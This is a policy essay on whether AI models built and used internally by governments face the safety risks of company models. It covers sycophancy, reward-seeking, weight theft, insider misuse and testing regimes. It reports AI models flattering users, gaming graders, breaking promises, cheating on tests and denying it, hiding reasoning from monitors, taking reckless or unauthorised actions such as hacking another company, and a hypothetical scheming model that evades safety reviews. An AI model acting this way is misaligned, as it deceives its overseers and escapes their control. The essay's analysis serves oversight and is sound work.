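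A developer can publish this kind of evidence for a model that the public can't use. Anthropic first did so in April, in its roughly 245-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company called tests of user wellbeing and political bias "less relevant" for a model with so few users, but still reported them, including tests on child safety, self-harm and eating disorders. It did so because it wanted to learn from the model while preparing others for general release. A government with no plans for a public model would not have that reason, and a full report on a secret model's hacking skills would help the government's adversaries.

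### How users corrected GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it flattered users and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

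Changing the weights on two training signals can change which answer training favours, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.54. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.62, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

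OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. The automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy for the release decision. In an A/B test, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users and later called this the wrong decision.

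After the release, OpenAI watched usage and user feedback for two days. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test models for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

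Users therefore helped cause GPT‑4o's sycophancy and then expose it. The few users in the A/B test had approved of the update, so a small group wasn't enough to reveal the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them could compare answers and post the worst ones. A state developer with a few hundred users would have had the approving ratings without the public reaction.

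Having many users matters even more for finding rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, it appears 500 times a week. In a laboratory where 1,000 people each have ten conversations a day, it appears about once every 100 days. Whoever sees it there may dismiss it as a fluke, and can't post a classified conversation online to ask whether anyone else has seen it.

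Public pressure also changed Fable 5 within two days. Besides its visible classifiers, the model had a hidden safeguard that weakened its answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). These critics understood the subject and could complain publicly, whereas staff who found a similar restriction in a classified model could complain only inside the government.

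### Lawsuits over harm to consumers

Users don't always complain when a chatbot harms them. Someone whose delusion it has encouraged may give it a thumbs-up, and the first complaint may come from a relative. Lawsuits are one way for people other than the user to object.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him (*Raine v. OpenAI*). OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. Seven more private suits followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions. State attorneys general also brought suits in October 2026.

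These are allegations, and lawsuits take far longer than the reaction that ended the GPT-4o update. But they can cost a company money and force it to hand over internal documents, which gives it a reason to prevent harm that doesn't show up in user ratings. A state developer that sells nothing makes no safety promises to consumers, and an analyst who gets bad advice from its model is more likely to report the problem to a supervisor than to consult a lawyer.

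### Pleasing officials instead of customers

Consumer companies have a reason to make models that people enjoy using, whether or not the answers are good for those people. OpenAI's A/B tests measure usage patterns as well as ratings. If people keep coming back to a model that praises their business plans, the model will do well on both measures. A state developer doesn't need subscribers, so it has less reason to reward such praise.

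But officials like agreement too. Suppose a ministry has its staff rate the model's briefings and trains the model on the ratings. If briefings that support the minister's sanctions plan get better marks than those that predict its failure, the model will learn to support such plans, just as GPT-4o learned to agree with users from their thumbs-up ratings. The raters may also share assumptions, since they work for the same organisation and often depend on the same superiors. No one has published a test of a state-built model for this problem, so the risk is inferred from how the training works.

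The consequences could also be larger. A chatbot that flatters a shop owner might lose that person some money, but a model could help start a war by telling a defence minister that an attack will be quick and easy.

Governments can also want their AI systems to be heavily used. The Pentagon's digital and AI chief cited GenAI.mil's user numbers to Congress as a sign of progress. An office whose budget depends on such numbers might also come to prefer a model that its users like.

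A state developer could test for flattery without any public users. It could give the model the same evidence twice, with opposite opinions from a senior official, and compare the two assessments. If the conclusion changes to match the opinion, the model is flattering the official. The test takes little work, but somebody has to be willing to run it and report the result to that official.

### Checking every answer

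A developer with few users could check each answer much more thoroughly than a company can. A classifier that has 5% as many active parameters as the main model and reads everything once would add at most about 5% to the cost of inference. OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, so even this light check would have cost it up to $440 million. A second full-size model that wrote a critique as long as each answer would roughly double the bill.

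For the laboratory in the earlier example, which works on five hard problems at a time, a year of inference takes only about 6% of the compute used to train the model. If five full-sized copies of the model checked every attempt, the total would still be only 36%. The laboratory finishes about 600 problems a year, so a staff of three or four experts could give each final answer a full day of one expert's time. If OpenAI's roughly one billion users each sent one message a week, OpenAI would need about 70,000 full-time checkers to spend ten seconds on each reply.

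Time is less of an obstacle too. The 2.9-trillion-parameter model described earlier takes about 17 seconds to write 3,000 tokens, and another 17 to write a critique of the same length. A consumer may not wait that long, but the delay hardly matters to a physicist whose program has been running all weekend.

The advantage disappears once a government gives its model to everyone. At the Pentagon's wartime level of use, the same model would need about 5,000 chips for its answers and about 5,000 more for full-length critiques. The department says it is already short of capacity, and its managers would probably use extra chips to answer more requests before using them to check answers.

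A builder that can run more checks won't necessarily choose to. The plans for Genesis-Science-1 are encouraging because they include recorded runs and human approval of important decisions. Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview when no customers had access, before letting its own staff use an early version widely. The company worried that the model might damage its internal systems.

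A government also has reason to protect its own networks, and scientists want correct results. But a government would be less likely to pay for checks on harm to people who don't use the model, such as someone the model wrongly lists as a security threat. That person can't see the model's answer, has no account to cancel, and may never learn that a model was involved.

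## Risks that do not depend on release to the public

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a developer can endanger the public just by having a powerful AI model or using it internally. A spy might steal the model, an employee might misuse it, or it might pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing a model before release therefore doesn't protect the public in the way that crash-testing a car before sale does, since most of the danger from a car is to the people who will drive it. A government that built such a model would face all of these risks even if it had no customers.

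### Fewer users, vetted users and guarded buildings

Keeping a model internal reduces the danger from outsiders, but it does less to reduce the danger from the model itself. Fewer people can ask the model for help with something harmful, and the developer has vetted those who can. The model also runs in a guarded building, perhaps on a network with no connection to the internet.

A model with few human users can still do a lot of work. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a model's users may include other AI systems, or may all be AI systems. The laboratory with 5,000 research agents in the earlier example generates 43 billion tokens a day, although only a few people may be in charge. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs. At that rate,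 and with 1,000 tokens per output, the laboratory's agents could make up to 4,300 such attempts a day.

Vetting employees does not test the model they use, and vetted employees often have more control over it than customers do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that a company's staff may be able to change a model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools. Some employees also use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A trusted employee can therefore do more damage than a customer, on purpose or by writing a careless instruction.

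Physical security keeps out intruders but doesn't protect against a model already running inside the building. The model may be able to read, write and run the developer's code, including code that trains or monitors later models. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). Keeping models on a network with no internet connection would make such a break-in much harder, but it wouldn't protect what is on that network, which in a government might include weapons designs.

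The table compares the three settings. The first two columns follow Kwon and Casper, and the last is an inference.

| | Model sold to the public | Company's internal model | State-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters and usage rules | Often weaker | Probably weaker where they would block official work |
| Permissions | Narrow, with access through a logged service | May include changing code and starting training runs | Broad for research agents, narrow for a model that only answers questions |
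| Changes to the model | Customers want stable versions | Frequent retraining and new connections | Some laboratories want to keep one version for years |
| Who can notice problems | Users, researchers, journalists and competitors | Staff | Staff with clearances, and any overseers with access |

Stix and colleagues expect developers to weaken safeguards on internal models, because safeguards often reduce a model's abilities and matter less to a company's reputation when no customers use the model. They call this part of their analysis speculative, since companies had published little about their internal models.

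### Misalignment from training

Misalignment can arise in training before a model has any users. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt at a task. Suppose the grader accepts any code that passes a set of tests. A model can then score well either by writing good code or by altering the tests.

A model can also learn a more general strategy, called reward-seeking by researchers, of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-aligned one, so training cannot correct it.

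*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model treats as true about its grader and measured the effect on its behaviour.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite, and in the other copy's documents these preferences are swapped. A model that serves its users should follow the users' preferences in both cases, while a reward-seeking model should follow the grader's. The documents never describe how AI models respond to these preferences, so the model can't imitate an example.

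The conflict between the two sides is essential. When the documents in early experiments gave only one side's preference, models inferred that the other side agreed. The team also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test.

If R is the share of answers in which the model uses a given style, the measure is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader prefers it}} - \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{users prefer it}}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$$

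A positive Δ means the model follows the grader more than the users. The logarithm matters when a model nearly always uses one style, because the percentage then has little room to rise.

The team applied this to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its wishes conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or, as a control, with EU law. When the documents described conflicts between two of these others instead, the results changed much less over the run.

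Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping its word and finishing the task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
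|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the grader rewarded finishing, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high early in training and nearly 70 times as high late in training. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents.

The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. That training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

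The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the evidence for a rise was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. Safety training might also have reduced the effect. But a state developer would probably use the same kind of reinforcement learning, and having no customers wouldn't protect it from this problem.

### What a state would reward

A state developer wouldn't train on consumers' ratings, which helped make GPT-4o flatter its users, but its own aims could cause other problems. Suppose an agency trains a model to break into practice networks and rewards attempts that set off no alarms. The model would get better at avoiding detection, and the agency would have to rely on monitors to detect the model's own misbehaviour. Similarly, a model trained to write cover stories for undercover officers would practise deceiving people convincingly. Such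 training would improve skills a model could use to deceive its own operators, but nobody has published evidence on whether it makes a model do so.

Some government work is also hard to grade. It may take years to learn whether a report about a foreign army's plans was right. Until then, a grader can only score something easier to observe, such as how closely the report resembles those of experienced analysts. A reward-seeking model could score well without being right about the army's plans. Weapons physics is easier to grade, because a laboratory can compare the model's predictions with records of past experiments.

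A patient state developer with no product launch to prepare for could spend more time looking for flaws in its graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in their measure during training might be a sign that a developer is rewarding the wrong behaviour. This check can be done without users, but the team had to adjust its documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

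### What companies have found in their own models

By almost every measure, Claude Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released. The company still thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them, because people give a more capable model harder tasks, more permissions and less supervision. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one but does ten times as many unsupervised tasks, it will cause five times as many incidents.

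Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Generally, the model took reckless measures to finish an assigned task. In rare cases, it also seemed to hide what it had done. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was pursuing a hidden goal of its own. After changes in training, the company saw no equally severe misbehaviour in the final version, although the model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

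When Anthropic first let its staff use the early versions, it didn't know how risky they were. Its 24-hour review had missed the worst behaviour, partly because the test sessions were too short and the behaviour was rare. A small group of testers also couldn't reproduce the variety of work at a whole company. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested.

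Anthropic found the worst problems by monitoring everyday internal use. A small trial with outside partners produced no reports of serious alignment incidents. So a state developer might not need customers to find faults like these, but it would need plenty of varied use and people to review that use.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether these companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to stop. It expected that agents would be able to make one substantially harder to stop within months. The companies could withdraw without public notice, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported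 nor central to its assessment. If these conditions affected the report, they probably made the companies look better.

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were alarmed by their companies' unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician had recently used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for over 150 years. The sources said that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders think the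 companies can fix this, while others want them to stop training new models.

The companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

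Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many employees share these fears or what exactly the tests found. But the account fits what Anthropic and METR had already published about less capable models. If the companies keep their best models to themselves, they will have powerful models and few outsiders to notice problems, much like a secret state project.

### A misaligned model in research and operations

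In one of Stix and colleagues' scenarios, a company assigns a model to improve its AI research. The model does well, so the company gives it more computing power and independence. Safety reviews and staff objections then slow it down. When the model quietly works around one of them, it makes faster progress, and training rewards that behaviour. Eventually the model is scheming, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides this from them. It may then weaken monitoring or influence the training of its successors.

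Automated research could also leave people less time to notice problems. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so that a year later the same performance takes a third of the training compute. If automated research raised this to nine times a year, a normal year's progress would take six months, because two threefold gains make a ninefold gain. METR recently estimated that AI makes research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, which would be close to this doubling in pace if algorithmic progress sped up by the same factor. It may not, because testing new ideas requires chips. A national laboratory with few chips would reach that limit sooner than a leading company.

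A state setting probably lowers this risk if physicists use the model only to answer questions or run simulations in an isolated environment, as in the plans for Genesis-Science-1. A project to reach advanced AI before a rival country would raise the risk, because the project would have a strong reason to automate its research and keep that research secret. Military operations could also raise the risk, because a commander with seconds to approve a target can't check the model's reasoning, and a mistake may kill people.

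### Theft of the weights

Anyone who steals a model's parameters, also called its weights, and has enough chips can run the model and retrain it to remove refusals. METR notes that a developer can end the risk of internal misuse by no longer using a model, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as the developer keeps them. Tests before a public release do little to reduce the risk of theft.

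A laboratory with few users can more easily protect its model from theft, because little text needs to leave the building. The 2.9-trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples takes up 2.9 terabytes. At about four bytes per token, a chatbot that sends a billion people one 500-token reply a week sends that much text in about ten days. Sending the same amount to 100 analysts who each receive 100,000 tokens a day would take about 200 years. The laboratory can therefore set a very low limit on outgoing data. But the model also fits on a portable drive, so guards would have to check what people carry out.

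Stix and colleagues list rival states, terrorist groups and competing companies among those who might steal a model. A state laboratory with isolated networks and experienced security staff would probably be harder for most of them to steal from than a company that runs copies of its model in many data centres. Secrecy also helps a little, because people are less likely to try to steal a model they haven't heard of.

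A rival state's intelligence service can spend years recruiting an employee, and a secret military model would be one of the most valuable things it could steal. If the model was trained on classified data, the thief may also get some of those secrets. Theft is probably less likely overall when a state holds the model, but a successful theft could do more damage.

### Misuse by insiders

An employee could use an internal model to steal money or attack somebody's computer. Stix and colleagues also mention a less obvious danger, in which an employee tampers with the training of the next model to give it a hidden loyalty. Later models might inherit that loyalty, even after the employee has left.

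Governments have some protection against misuse by their own staff. They investigate people before giving them access, can record everything they do, and can send them to prison for leaking secrets. But an agency may combine a model that rarely refuses with hacking tools and files on millions of people. Classified work also often keeps teams apart, so a colleague who sees a strange request may assume it belongs to a project they aren't allowed to know about. Misuse would probably be less frequent than at a company with a similar number of staff, but it could do more harm.

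Giving fewer people access reduces the number who might misuse the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each user has a 0.1% chance of seriously misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one user does so is 95% with 3,000 users and 3% with 30. But a smaller group also has fewer people who could report misuse, which is a serious problem if the person misusing the model is in charge.

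### Power in the hands of a few officials

A minister who wants to know which journalists are talking to the opposition would normally need a team of analysts, any of whom could refuse or warn somebody. A model that complies with every order could do the team's work. Stix and colleagues describe a similar danger in a company, where an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to a new model and use it to gain power, either deliberately or little by little. They point out that coups have usually needed many conspirators, but one that relied on AI might need very few.

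They note that many of these concerns would remain if AI companies merged with a government project. Government control is better in one respect, because voters can remove a president but couldn't remove the chief executive of a company with cyberweapons and intelligence as good as a state's. But a government already has police, soldiers and secret files, so its leaders would need less help from a model to abuse their power. The risk is probably greater if only a few officials know about the state project, because voters then can't object to it.

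A model that refuses clearly illegal orders could provide some of the protection that human staff do. But governments have asked for models that refuse less, and whoever controls the training can remove the refusals. Changing a model's standing instructions may be enough to change what it tells people. Stix and colleagues cite a report that Grok 3, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was for a time instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemed to confirm the report. A similar instruction in a classified model could affect every briefing a president reads without the president knowing.

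## Who would test a state-built model

A hidden instruction in a state-built model could go unnoticed for years unless someone outside the project had the right to examine the model. Developers, outside evaluators and government testers examine company models today. A state project could keep some of these arrangements, but many work because the tester and the builder have different employers.

### Who tests company models now

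Developers do most of the testing. They run benchmarks, hire experts to attack their models, and publish the results in system cards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies choose. This claim omits government testers, but they too need a company's consent to see a model before its release.

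Outside testers find flaws that developers miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave American and British government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers got past them with universal jailbreaks and requests written in cipher, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

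Government testers may also ask questions that a developer has little reason to ask. When the UK's AI Security Institute checked whether five frontier models cheated on hacking tasks, all five did, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A developer that wants high scores has less reason to look into how its model got them, even if that developer is a government.

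### CAISI and its task force

The main civilian tester in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has testing agreements with five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

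Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to break into a power station's control system, testers can't tell whether it could, so they test a version that doesn't refuse. A state-built model for cleared analysts would probably refuse few requests, so its testers could often do without a separate version.

CAISI also leads a task force called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They contribute experts and equipment to test models on nuclear,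 chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and other military matters. CAISI's agreements with the companies allow testing in classified environments, so a weapons physicist could question a company's model about subjects that most CAISI staff presumably know little about.

CAISI gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, its entire budget would rent about 570 H100 chips for a year.

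CAISI also has little protection from politics. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director resigned within months. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

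CAISI has made some of its work public. In July, NIST (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and NIST is now inviting comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with a task. But ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that officials will alter or withhold its findings. A government that is reluctant to publish test results for its country's commercial models will probably be even more reluctant to publish results for models it built itself.

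### The NSA's classified benchmarks

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the NSA a central part in testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order creates no licence requirement.

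Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, although the rest of the system is mostly voluntary. But the order doesn't require them to hand over an unreleased model.

The public knows little about how the tests work. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework for companies is unclassified but unpublished. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the order doesn't require the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to regulating such an important technology with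 rules that are both secret and voluntary.

The test questions are worth keeping secret because developers could otherwise train on them, even by accident, and a detailed hacking test might teach attackers something. Keeping the general procedure secret has a less obvious benefit, and it prevents independent experts from pointing out weaknesses.

The NSA is also a keen user of AI. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The article cites a New York Times report that the agency was already trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This experience probably makes the NSA a better judge of hacking ability. But if its testers concluded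 that a model was too dangerous to use, the agency would lose a tool it wants. CISA, a more defensive agency, might have balanced this, but it has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center.

The order wouldn't do much to control a state-built model. Its 30-day access period comes before a model's release, and a secret model may never be released. The benchmarks cover hacking, so a model that deceives its operators could pass. An openly published state model may not be covered either. Defense One reports that the White House has left open-weight models out of the programme, which would seem to exclude Genesis-Science-1, whose developers plan to publish its parameters.

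### When the tester and the builder share an employer

The table shows what might happen to each arrangement if the US government were the developer. The last column is an inference from who takes part now and on what terms.

| Arrangement | How it works for company models | If the government built the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Company staff test before release and publish a system card | Would continue, probably without the system card |
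| Outside evaluators | Companies invite them and agree terms | Only evaluators with clearances, by invitation |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with five companies | Would need a wider mandate |
| TRAINS | Agencies lend experts to test company models | Would work well technically, but some members might be the builders |
| NSA benchmarks | Classified tests of hacking ability | Easy to apply, but the NSA might be the builder or a main user |
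| UK AI Security Institute | Companies give it access, and it publishes findings | Only if the US shared the model with Britain |

CAISI would need a wider mandate because its present one is about commercial systems. Under that mandate, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations" and coordinates with defence and intelligence agencies on the rest.

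A government that develops its own model has the advantage of not needing anyone's consent to test it. A president could order a national laboratory to hand its model to CAISI, whereas the June order only invites companies to take part. But the president could also cancel the test. Suppose the Energy Department has promised a model to military planners by March, and in February CAISI finds that the model sometimes hides its reasoning. The energy secretary could ask the White House to overrule CAISI, and both sides would have to accept the decision. A company in the same position could also lobby the White House, but it wouldn't have the same boss as CAISI's staff.

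It would still be better for one department to build the model and another to test it. The Energy Department's laboratories have much of the expertise needed to test a model for nuclear risks, so if one of them built the model, the testers might work at the same laboratory. They would know the subject, but their next jobs might depend on the project.

### Secret data and cleared experts

In a few fields, a state builder could test its model better than any company can. Suppose a model proposes a change to the design of a nuclear weapon. A company's testers can't tell whether the change would work, because the information they need is classified. A weapons designer at Livermore might know within minutes, but couldn't explain the answer to the company. If Livermore had built the model, the designer could tell the builders what was right or wrong.

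Secret questions also make better tests, because models can't have seen the answers in training. Scale AI, which builds AI tests, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the company tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said governments need their own tests because models learn the widely available ones.

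A state builder could easily lose the advantage of having secret test data by training its model on the same data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions in a test and can work out 40% of the others. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%, although it can solve only 40% of new problems. An inflated score does little harm in a test of dangerous knowledge, because it makes people more careful, but it could do great harm in a test of whether the model's predictions about ageing warheads are reliable. A laboratory would therefore have to set aside part of its archive before training began, and give control of it to a team that doesn't work for the builders.

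### How laboratories check weapons without exploding them

The weapons laboratories have long experience of judging a dangerous technology that they can't fully test. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, after conducting more than 1,000. Since then, the laboratories have relied on computer simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work, and they have checked those simulations in two ways.

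Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Staff run the program on a problem whose exact answer they know, using finer and finer grids. With a common type of method, halving the distance between grid points should cut the error to a quarter, say from 8% to 2%. If the error only falls to 4%, the program probably contains a mistake, even if its answers look reasonable.

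Validation means checking that the equations describe the real world. The laboratories compare simulations with records of old test explosions and with new experiments, such as X-raying mock-ups as they implode. Some underground experiments use real plutonium, but too little of it, or in the wrong shape, to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists learn most when they record a prediction before the experiment, because they can't then adjust the program to fit the result.

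The laboratories combine the evidence by comparing margins with uncertainties:

$$\text{confidence ratio} = \frac{M}{U}$$

M is the margin, the distance between a part's expected performance and the minimum it needs, and U is the uncertainty in that distance. The first stage of a thermonuclear weapon must release enough energy to set off the second. In an invented example, simulations predict 10 units of energy and the second stage needs 7, so the margin is 3. If the uncertainty is 1.5, the ratio M/U is 2. A ratio close to 1 would be a warning that the part might fail.

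Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the explosive part of the weapons, also review each other's assessments, and each laboratory has a "red team" that looks for flaws. Every year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories assess in writing the weapons they are responsible for, including whether they think a test explosion is necessary. These assessments go up to the president.

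Much of this would carry over to AI. A second laboratory could review the first one's tests, a red team could try to prove both of them wrong, and a named director could sign the result. Staff could predict how often a model will misbehave before they give it a new kind of task. They could also compare safety margins with measurement uncertainty. Suppose the laboratory requires its monitors to catch 99% of sabotage attempts, and they catch 99.6% in tests, with an uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points. The ratio of margin to uncertainty is then 0.6/0.2, or 3.

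The number would mean less for a model than it does for a warhead, though. Weapons simulations rest on well-established physics, but no comparable equations predict what a language model will do with an unfamiliar task. The weapons laboratories also have records of more than 1,000 explosions, and nobody has similar records of AI disasters. Models can change much faster than warheads, since a developer may retrain one or give it new tools every few weeks. And unlike a warhead, a model like Mythos Preview may pick up signs of a test and behave differently.

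In one way, AI is easier to test, because the testers can run the actual model as often as they like. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of tasks, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tasks is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a model fails at a rate of one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in three million tasks is about 5%. Three million tasks without a failure would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate is below one in a million. At 1,000 tokens each, the laboratory with 5,000 research agents could run them in under two hours. But the result holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and the model can't tell them apart. Testers also can't let a model help a beginner make a dangerous virus, so they have to use a harmless one and estimate from it how much the model would help with a dangerous one, much as weapons scientists rely on experiments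 that stop short of an explosion.

The weapons system also depends on having a second laboratory with its own experts and programs. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore built their Chandler model together, so no weapons laboratory is left to review it from the outside. Similarly, a government with enough chips for only one frontier model would probably put its best people on the same team, leaving few equally experienced people to review their work.

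### Evaluators inside companies and inside a secret project

Leading AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The last column of the table is an inference from how classified work normally operates.

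| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Classified state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | People with security clearances |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope for each evaluator | Whatever the agency decides they need to know |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto reports | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for delays | Only after the government has reviewed the text |
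| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information | Anything classified |

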